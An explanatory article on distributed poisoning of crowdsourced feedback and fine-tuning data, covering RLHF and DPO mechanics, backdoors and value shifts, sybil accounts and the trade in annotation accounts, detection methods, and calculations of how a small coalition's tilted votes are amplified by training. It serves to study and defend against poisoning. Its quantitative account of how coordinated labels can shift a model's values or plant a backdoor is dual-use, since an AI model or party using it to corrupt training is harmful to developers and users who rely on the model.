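# Distributed poisoning of crowdsourced feedback and fine-tuning data

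## How crowd contributions shape a model

Distributed poisoning manipulates an AI model through training data supplied by many accounts. Companies that build chatbots get some of this data from contractors who grade answers, users who pick the better of two replies, and volunteers who write example conversations. A group with enough of these accounts could spread a manipulation so thinly that each contribution looks ordinary, while the combined effect changes how the model behaves. The group would use the same forms and buttons as everyone else and wouldn't need access to the company's computers.

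### From a click to a trained model

In pre-training, a large language model learns to continue text from a vast collection of documents, and it reproduces the patterns in them, including harmful ones. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns to give answers that people or other models favour; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct.

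Preference tuning begins with contributors comparing a model's answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described how contractors do this work for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. A preference pair consists of the prompt, two answers and the contractor's verdict on which is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that when several people judge the same pair, the developer may merge their verdicts into one, for instance by majority rule.

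The pairs then train a reward model, a second model whose only output is a score. The link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

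Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, averaged over all pairs. Each label raises the score of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite verdict. A label that the model expected hardly moves it, and a surprising one moves it a good deal. If a share $p$ of contributors prefers A on the same pair, the pushes balance where the score gap equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$. So a dissenting label still counts, because it narrows the gap. (Majority rule applied beforehand would throw that information away.)

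In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model now writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the goal as maximising

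$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The reward model scores answers that no contributor ever saw, to prompts that no contributor ever judged. A label's influence therefore reaches well past the pair it belonged to.

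Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on contributors' verdicts, without a reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x))$, which measures how much training has raised the probability of that answer.

Example answers affect the model more directly than votes do. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi(y|x)$, which makes the model more likely to produce the contributor's answer $y$, word by word, when given the prompt $x$ or a similar one. The contributor also writes the text the model learns from, rather than only choosing between existing texts as a voter does.

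### Four ways in

Paid annotation is the best documented channel. *You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work at Mercor, a company that sells training data. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes the feature's opening. In the Chinese text on the news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), Katya signs a contract, agrees to a background check and installs monitoring software. Several hundred people on the first project wrote prompts that a user might plausibly send, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On a second project, workers graded real conversations. Managers called the customer only "the client". Depending on the project, one paid contributor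 may thus write prompts, answers and grading rules, or only grade conversations.

The vendor knows which labeller did which work. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, describes platforms that test labellers on questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each person. The developer who receives the data may see much less. According to *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner usually does not know the full provenance of its preference data.

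Ordinary users supply votes when ChatGPT occasionally shows them two answers side by side and asks which is better. They write the prompt but neither answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that such users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that the usual quality checks don't work on them because a platform cannot plant test questions among prompts that users write or require anyone to label the same thing twice. Cai and Li's remedy needs each user's voting history, so it works only if votes stay linked to accounts. Users also supply prompts for paid rating work. In Project Lily, a contractor rates responses to a user's prompt on a dashboard that omits the username.

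Red-teaming pools consist of people who try to make a model misbehave and then rate how badly it did. Members have more freedom than voters because they write the human side of the whole conversation and judge the outcome. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming work, crowd workers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn and afterwards rated how successful their attack was. The public transcripts identify each member by an arbitrary number. The preference pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that Anthropic released the same year, contain the chosen and rejected conversations but nothing to identify who chose between them.

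Volunteer and open instruction corpora give contributors the widest scope. In OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, volunteers wrote prompts and assistant replies and ranked other people's replies. The released messages keep a pseudonymous user number, but anyone who copies and merges the corpus can drop that column. Some open corpora contain little human writing. For example, a language model generated the answers in Alpaca, a popular corpus.

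What a contributor controls matters more than what the channel is called. Duan and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sets the labels from one who can only submit items for others to label. The second attacker has to get honest people to choose the answer that serves the attack, which is harder but leaves no dishonest votes for an auditor to find.

### How much the crowd still counts in 2026

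Human labels no longer make up most feedback data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) takes as its normal case a dataset with more labels from an AI judge than from humans, because AI labels cost so little. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares answers against written principles. Lambert describes post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores newly generated answers.

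People still play a part in the process, though. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper with Anthropic co-authors, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about it. Developers' spending also suggests that human input matters. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. Revenue is a crude measure, since it also covers evaluation work and reflects high fees. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that figure as the going rate for a civil rights attorney, though developers would be unlikely to pay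 such rates for data that made no difference.

The work has also moved from voting to writing rules. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language-model judge checks an answer against a list of explicit criteria and combines the results into a single score. No outsider votes on the answers, but such rubrics come from material like Katya's checklists. One criterion can affect the score of every answer graded with it, so an attacker who helped write the rubric would have more influence per item than a voter has.

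Only automatically checked rewards fully exclude outside preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues discuss a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in which the model writes several answers to one problem, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. This stage uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. The protection comes from the fixed rule rather than GRPO itself, which developers of image generators also use with reward models trained on human choices. It also applies only to that stage of training. A model trained to code using automatic tests may have learned how to behave towards users from example answers and preference pairs, and fixed rules are of little use for judging tone, politics or when to refuse. AI feedback offers partial protection because outsiders don't label the answer pairs, but a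 judge model that developers tuned on human preferences can pass on whatever those preferences contained.

### Backdoors and shifts in values

Data poisoning means adding or altering training items so that the resulting model behaves in a way its developer does not want. If the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model has a backdoor. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a prompt format. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

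A value shift has no trigger, so the model leans towards one brand, one party or one view of acceptable risk whenever the subject comes up, for every user. Backdoors are meant to leave behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent, and Fu and colleagues measured how well they do this. In one of their attacks, the aim was to make a model mention a chosen company or political topic. They scored success as the rate of mentions with the trigger minus the rate in a clean model, and stealth as one minus the absolute difference between the rates in the poisoned model without the trigger and the clean model. Across the models they tested, behaviour without the trigger generally stayed within 2% of normal. A value shift is meant to change behaviour without a trigger, so a successful one would score low on stealth.

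Value shifts can be hard to catch in practice because developers lack a clean model for comparison. Fu and colleagues could train one because they had made the poisoned data themselves and knew which items to leave out. A developer who suspects bias in data from thousands of strangers doesn't know which items to remove, and a mild bias on a contested subject may look like the crowd's real preference.

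### What makes poisoning distributed

The attacker is a coalition of contributors working towards a shared goal. They may be separate people or sybil accounts, which one party secretly controls and may have bought on a black market. Members submit data through the normal interface and cannot edit other people's contributions or change the training code. Two quantities describe the coalition's strength. The coalition share, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of the relevant training items that its members supply, and the tilt, $\delta$, is how far a member's rate of preferring some attribute departs from the honest average.

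Poisoning is distributed when it meets three conditions:

- The items come from many accounts, so that removing any one of them changes little.
- Each item passes inspection. A reviewer who read it alone would find a defensible vote or a decent answer.
- The effect is joint. The items change the model together, though no one account's share would do so noticeably.

Sanderson and colleagues give direct evidence of a joint effect, though from poisoning spread across training stages rather than accounts. They planted a backdoor in the supervised fine-tuning data, and clean preference training afterwards brought its success rate to near zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data also had almost no effect. When they poisoned both, the backdoor came back in the larger models but not in the smallest. They call the false reassurance of testing each attack separately the "single-attacker illusion".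 Their experiments do not meet the inspection condition, however, because the poisoned examples replaced refusals with plainly harmful answers that an attentive reader would reject. The strong results also came from a single adversary using one trigger in both stages. When two adversaries used different triggers, each trigger had at most its own separate effect and the later stage dominated, so joint effects seem to depend on a common aim.

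Carelessness has no aim at all. Cai and Li model a voter's choice as

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

where $p$ is the share of the population that prefers A and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the voter's attentiveness. At $\eta = 0$ the voter flips a coin. Inattention pulls the vote towards one half but never past it, so careless voters weaken the crowd's preference without reversing it. Spam made only to collect a fee mostly does the same, except where it favours, say, the answer on the left or the longer one.

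Real workforces contain a fair amount of this. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, and that several people lost their jobs for letting a chatbot do the work. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. Deliberately picking the worst answer amounts to a negative $\eta$, which Cai and Li's model does not allow for. It is sabotage, but this contractor acted alone and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The chatbot users are harder for a defender to deal with, because if many of them rely on the same model, their labels will share its biases and may look coordinated when they are not.

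Honest disagreement is even harder to distinguish from a coalition's votes. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, two hired raters picked the same answer only about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* Honest votes can also push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A religious or political minority voting sincerely can also meet all three conditions: many accounts, defensible votes and a visible combined effect. A coalition differs because its members vote to a plan or one party votes many times, but neither fact appears in a preference pair.

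Whether dissent counts as error depends on what the developer wants from the crowd. Coyne separates three roles. Contributors may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case disagreement is noise and the designers can overrule it. They may provide evidence, either about facts, where agreement is a good sign, or about what a community thinks, where disagreement is part of the answer. Or they may hold some authority as representatives of the public, in which case nobody should expect them to agree. In the last two roles, a developer may have reason to give a minority's votes extra weight, but a coalition that passed for such a minority would get that weight too.

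## How one party can hold many accounts, and how they are found

A coalition needs many accounts, and one party can supply them all by opening each under a different name. Security researchers call this a sybil attack, after *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, worked out what preventing one would require. Such networks often give the same job to several computers so that one dishonest machine cannot spoil the result, but this protection fails if the computers are really one machine using several names. Crowdsourced feedback has the same weakness, because a developer who takes the majority verdict of five raters assumes that they are five different people.

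### Why extra identities are cheap

Douceur asked how anyone could tell strangers apart without a trusted authority to vouch for them. One option is to give each newcomer a task that uses a scarce resource, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. The weakest honest participant must be able to complete the task, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass as $\rho$ different newcomers. All newcomers must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names.

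Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network admits anyone whom $q$ existing members have accepted. Attackers who get $q$ names in can then vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain if honest members run their checks at different times. With $|C|$ honest members, the attacker shows a different name to each batch of $q$ and ends up with

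$$g = \lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$$

accepted identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100. A system that can withstand a fraction $\varphi$ of bad identities can then withstand only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of bad parties.

These results apply fairly directly to annotation. If a platform tests newcomers one at a time, one capable person can take the same entrance exam for account after account. Charging $c$ per account only limits an attacker with budget $B$ to $B/c$ accounts, and raising $c$ may drive away poor honest contributors before it stops a rich attacker.

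That leaves a central authority that gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the most commonly cited remedy but points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each person gets only one. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Annotation companies do this for their own workers, with mixed success.

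### The trade in annotation accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover look at the market for accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so someone in Kenya or India can earn more through an account registered in Spain or the United States. Dealers open accounts in the names of people in those countries and sell the accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some genuine account holders rent theirs out and split the pay with whoever does the work.

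The reporters invented a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A dealer with a Kenyan phone number began an Outlier application in Bartolome's name, connecting through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier texted Bartolome's phone and asked for a photo ID. The dealer claimed to prepare ten such accounts a day for work.

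That number is a dealer's boast, and there is reason to doubt it. When the reporters tried to buy an account from another dealer, they paid $70, then $30 for a supposedly necessary extra, and got nothing but a demand for $50 more. A complaint from the organiser of a team of workers is more believable. The organiser said that Outlier had blocked 40 of the team's accounts, and didn't know why. If this is true, one person had assembled dozens of accounts, and Outlier had caught them. An Outlier worker in Germany had also noticed many more bans. Outlier did not answer the reporters' questions directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses several layers of fraud detection.

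A coalition's share depends on who works on a particular project. Forty accounts on a project with 400 contributors would be 10% of the contributors, and might produce more than 10% of the labels. The same forty accounts would be a tiny part of Outlier's whole workforce, which noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts at more than 900,000.

Other reporting suggests that the trade is widespread. Briefly's *AI training is booming* says Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Internal documents also showed that Scale AI had struggled with duplicate accounts for years. Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* counts 80 similar groups, with a combined membership of more than 800,000,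 that trade in accounts for Uber, DoorDash and other gig-work apps.

Spammers also got into a Scale AI programme for Google in 2023 and 2024, according to documents that Inc. magazine obtained and Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale AI was meant to staff the programme with subject experts, but contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and chatbot output. A former manager recalled that Scale AI had once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Some of the people Scale AI removed came back using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything.

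The motive in all these cases is pay, which limits the harm because someone who wants to keep a lucrative account has good reason to do ordinary work. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that accounts get suspended for poor work. But an organiser who tells a team when to work and which account to use could also tell the team how to vote.

There is no publicly documented case of a group using feedback data to shift a language model's values. The nearest precedent comes from spam filtering. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts within a few months. The spammers corrupted labels to make money, whereas the people who trade in Outlier accounts mostly want to be paid for producing labels. A similar campaign against a chatbot would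 be harder to notice, because a slight bias in its answers is less obvious than spam in an inbox.

### Willing participants and automated accounts

A coalition can do without false names if enough real people want to join. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say openly that they want to damage it. They ask website owners to link to faulty material, mostly code with logic errors, so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. An insider told The Register that members of the project work for major American AI companies.

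Poison Fountain targets scraped web data, not votes or example answers. Nobody knows how many sites have joined, or whether developers can filter the material out. But the campaign shows that people will organise in public to spoil training data for a cause. If a similar campaign asked its supporters to vote a certain way in a chatbot's comparison prompts, each would be a real person with one account, so they would all pass even a perfect identity check. The defender's main advantage would be that a public appeal is easy to read. Paid annotation would be harder to enter, since supporters would first have to get hired.

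Paid helpers fall somewhere between sybil accounts and willing participants. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes the same identity problem in software jobs rather than annotation. North Korean teams pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify fraudulent identities and keep work laptops running at home. The teams also subcontract whole jobs to freelancers, who may not know who is behind the work. As far as the FBI knows, no other country organises employment fraud at this level. The money and stolen data go to the North Korean government, and nothing in the warning suggests an interest in how AI models behave. Still, the warning shows that a determined state can keep many borrowed identities in use for years.

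Until recently, every extra account also needed a person to do its work. Language models have largely removed that need. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, which are questions meant to expose careless or automated respondents. Westwood estimated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election, partly because the polls were close. Real respondents also use language models. In another 2025 study, by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of the participants said they had used one to help with open-ended survey questions.

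Surveys are a fair comparison for simple preference votes, which are short, cheap and mostly multiple-choice. They are a weaker comparison for projects where each item takes hours and another worker reviews it. Even on those projects, reviewers have little evidence to work with. Scale AI had advised supervisors on the Google programme to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognise chatbot text. Cox reports that by 2026, reviewers on OpenAI projects were forbidden to use such tools, which their instructions described as unreliable. They were to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and never tell the worker what had made them suspicious. Typical clues were repeated words, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work. Only speed would help with a preference vote, because it contains no prose.

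### Documents, devices and sign-up times

Most platforms start by checking documents. According to AlgorithmWatch, a new Outlier worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, supplies identification and tax details, and sets up payment. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that Outlier's privacy policy allows it to collect selfies and facial measurements, and that a company called Persona handles verification. Comparing faces, tax numbers or bank details across accounts can expose one person behind several names.

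These checks are better at catching invented identities than real people who let others use their accounts. If a real resident of Spain rents out their account, the passport, face, tax number and bank account are all genuine. The owner can privately pay the worker their share, so the platform's payment records look normal.

Repeating the check makes borrowing harder. Douceur similarly suggested repeatedly asking computers that claim to be storing data for new excerpts, so that the same storage cannot serve another identity in the meantime. If a platform asks for a live face at unpredictable times, the account's owner has to stay on call, which makes each rented account more expensive to keep, but the platform still can't tell who is choosing between the answers.

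If thirty accounts log in from the same laptop, or from one network address in rapid succession, one person or team probably runs them. Residential proxies weaken the evidence from addresses by making each account appear to connect from a different home. The organiser who had lost 40 accounts was sure that the proxies were not to blame, so Outlier may have been using other signals. The FBI reports that North Korean teams now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that they lose fewer when one home is discovered. This also leaves fraud teams fewer machines to connect at any one address.

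Sign-up times can reveal accounts made in bulk. Researchers at LinkedIn described a system in 2015 that grouped new accounts by registration date and network address, then judged each group as a whole. Fifty new accounts whose names and email addresses follow the same formula are suspicious, even if each one looks ordinary on its own. The method can catch such accounts before they have done any work. It works much less well against accounts that people opened separately, years ago, and later sold or rented. The FBI notes that North Korean teams pay for accounts like these, with long and legitimate histories.

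None of these signals is strong enough to use alone, so the FBI recommends combining them, an approach it calls "identity in depth". A rough calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose that one account in a hundred is fake, and that each of three warning signs is five times as common among fake accounts as among honest ones. If the signs are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds by 125:

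$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5^3 = \frac{125}{99} \approx 1.26$$

This gives a 56% chance that the account is fake, up from 1%, but a platform that banned every such account would still be wrong 44% of the time. Real signs also overlap, which weakens the result further. For example, an honest worker who is travelling may show a new device, an unfamiliar address and odd working hours all at once. A sensible platform would have a person look more closely at an account with a score like this.

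### Using the links between accounts

Other methods use the connections between accounts instead of documents. An attacker can create any number of accounts and make them all friends with each other, but getting a real person to accept a friend request is harder. If few such requests succeed, the fake accounts form a cluster connected to the honest network by only a few links, known as attack edges. Someone who started at an honest account and kept moving to a random friend would seldom enter the fake cluster.

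SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns this idea into a test. Each account fixes at random which outgoing link follows each incoming one, so paths that enter by the same link always leave by the same link. An existing member accepts a newcomer if their two paths cross. In an honest network of $n$ accounts, paths of roughly $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps almost always cross. Paths from the fake cluster must pass through the attack edges, and those that use the same edge in the same direction follow the same route from there. This limits the number of fake accounts accepted to about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ per attack edge.

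That limit is still high for a network with a million accounts. SybilLimit, a 2008 successor by mostly the same team, uses many short paths instead of a few long ones and reduces the limit to about $\log n$ fake accounts per attack edge. In the team's experiments with a million accounts, it let in around 200 times fewer fakes than its predecessor.

SybilRank, published by Qiang Cao and colleagues in 2012, ranks accounts rather than accepting or rejecting them. It assigns trust to a few accounts that staff have checked, then spreads that trust along friendship links. It stops after about $\log n$ steps, when the trust has spread through the honest network but little has leaked across the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links, so that popular accounts get no advantage, and puts the accounts with the lowest resulting scores at the top of the list for inspection.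 On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake.

All three methods assume that attack edges are rare and that honest accounts are well connected to each other. This assumption can fail even on social networks. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues found that most fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, had made friends with real users and few had links to other fakes, so there was no separate cluster for a graph method to find.

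Annotation platforms have a more basic problem, which is that workers have no friends list. A platform can build a graph from referrals, shared devices or shared bank accounts, but most honest workers will have no links in it. Someone who answered an advert and works alone at home would look just as isolated as a fake account, and trust spreading from checked accounts would never reach either. Referrals can also mislead. An organiser who recruits real people through a referral scheme gains genuine links to them, and some of those people may later rent out their accounts. The same gap exists for chatbot users, who come to talk to a model and not to each other. Graphs may still help with fake accounts that share equipment, but there they mostly repeat what the device checks have already found. (Platforms can also link accounts by how similarly they label, which is a different method with its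 own problems.)

### What strict checks cost

Much of the burden of these checks falls on honest contributors. In October 2026 noyb, a European privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI in four countries over what it called illegal tracking and invasive biometric checks on Outlier workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators had not ruled on them when Popular AI examined Outlier's published rules the following week. On monitored projects, software takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can show private messages or information about other people. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Workers who refuse the monitoring can't do paid work on those projects. Scale AI says it needs these measures to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately.

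The complaints are about the amount of data, but mistakes are also a problem. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that one of Scale AI's exposed documents listed people the company had "mistakenly banned". The FBI warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate workers, and that screening by name can also punish victims of identity theft.

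Cruder rules can also damage the data. Landymore reports that Scale AI memos called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban may stop some spam, but it also removes every honest contributor in those countries. If their preferences differ from everyone else's, removing them shifts the average the model learns, as a coalition could. For a developer who wants a model to serve people worldwide, the ban could cause the sort of shift it should help prevent.

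Volunteer projects have the fewest ways to stop one party from holding many accounts. A company can ask workers for a passport because it pays them, and it can also pay someone to inspect the passport. Contributors to a project like OpenAssistant are unpaid, and many would leave rather than send identity documents to strangers. Those with the most to fear from a leak, such as people living under repressive governments, would probably leave first. Organisers could instead give new accounts little influence until they have built up a record of good work, or accept only people with an established account on a site like GitHub. These rules make a quick flood of new accounts less useful, but they would not stop a group willing to do good work for a few months first.

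## How small tilts in preference labels add up

A slight bias in some contributors' votes can visibly change the model, because training adds up votes that lean the same way and then amplifies the result.

### A coalition of 5%

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons from 5,000 accounts, with 20 labels from each. In every pair, one answer has an attribute that the other lacks, such as a favourable mention of some company. Honest contributors don't care about the attribute, so they choose the answer that has it half the time. A coalition of 250 accounts ($\varepsilon = 5\%$) chooses it 80% of the time ($\delta = 0.3$). The pooled rate becomes

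$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.515,$$

or $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\delta$. A typical coalition member picks the attribute 16 times out of 20, where an honest contributor would average 10. Over the coalition's 5,000 labels, that makes 1,500 extra votes.

Chance alone would rarely move the pooled rate of 100,000 honest votes more than 0.3 percentage points from 50%, so a shift of 1.5 points is too large to be noise. But a developer who doesn't know the honest rate could mistake the shift for a mild public preference.

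Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 51.5% corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.515/0.485) \approx 0.06$. For small tilts the difference is roughly $4\varepsilon\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the coalition's share of the votes and $\delta$ is each member's tilt away from 50%, so a larger coalition can produce the same difference with a smaller tilt per member. If 1,500 accounts chose the attribute 55% of the time, they would also produce a difference of 0.06, and each would change only about one vote in twenty from its honest choice.

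### How training enlarges the difference

How far this difference grows depends on $\beta$, the price that RLHF puts on moving away from the starting model. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. If the starting model gives A with probability $q_0$ and the tuned model gives it with probability $q$, training maximises

$$q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right].$$

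Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}.$$

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of A by $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$. With a reward difference of 0.06 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$, and a model that started at 50:50 ends at about 65:35. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same model would choose the coalition's answer more than 99% of the time.

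*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for RLHF and DPO. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers A, perfect training multiplies the starting odds of A by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), so training raises the crowd's odds to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the model starts at even odds, an 80:20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999% chance that it gives A. Without any penalty, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, the best policy is always to give the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead.

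Some exaggeration of the majority preference is useful because it corrects random labeling errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and that much of this is probably random error. A developer who weakened the effect to limit a coalition's influence would also correct fewer careless labels.

### Near-ties and clear majorities

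The table applies the formula to different levels of honest support, for a model that starts at 50:50 with $\beta = 0.1$. The coalition still makes up 5% of contributors and chooses the attribute 80% of the time.

| Honest support for the attribute | Pooled rate with the coalition | Tuned model without the coalition | Tuned model with the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 50% | 65% |
| 49% | 50.6% | 40% | 55% |
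| 45% | 46.8% | 12% | 21% |
| 40% | 42.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The coalition can reverse the model's choice only if honest support for the attribute is above about 48.4%. Even if its members voted for the attribute every time, that threshold would fall only to 47.4%. If honest raters oppose it 70:30, the coalition more than triples how often the attribute appears, but only from 2 answers in 10,000 to 7. The model exaggerates the majority preference, which helps a coalition when honest raters are almost evenly split but limits its effect when they have a clear preference.

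People's preferences often seem to split almost evenly when researchers look at one attribute at a time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answer people preferred. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and found that when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged exactly one of two answers as toxic, voters preferred that answer 50.89% of the time.

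Votes on individual prompts can be lopsided even when the average is near 50%. Voters might strongly favour a rude answer when they ask for insulting jokes and strongly dislike one when they ask for advice. The average would then look like a tie, but a small coalition couldn't reverse the result on either kind of prompt. The non-toxic answers in Chatbot Arena were also often refusals, so some voters may have chosen the toxic answer only because it answered their question.

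### Where real training departs from the formula

Real models learn their preference data much less thoroughly than the formula assumes. Chen and colleagues found that, after an adjustment for length, four open models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 53% or 54% of pairs. Perfect training would have reached a median of 97% or 98% for three of them and 73% for the fourth, Google's Gemma. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to DPO, which rarely reverses the starting model's ordering of two answers. A coalition would face the same obstacle, but it might still partly succeed, since making an answer somewhat more common doesn't require making it the most likely one.

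The effect also depends on how likely the starting model is to give the answer. Multiplying the odds by 1.82 raises a 50% probability to 65%, but a 1% probability to only 1.8%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting model never gives an answer, no number of votes will produce it.

The formula can also err in the other direction, because it describes two answers with fixed scores, whereas a real model can write countless answers, a few of which may have extremely high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that under strong optimisation these rare answers can dominate, and can even reverse the direction in which behaviour moves. The 65:35 figure is best read as an illustration of how a small difference can grow, not as a forecast or an upper limit.

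### What one flipped label does

Suppose the model gives the recorded verdict a probability of 0.7. The label then pushes the model toward that verdict with a strength of 0.3, the probability of the opposite verdict. Flipping the label replaces this with a push of 0.7 in the other direction, a total change of 1. The change would also be 1 if the model had started at 0.5 or 0.99.

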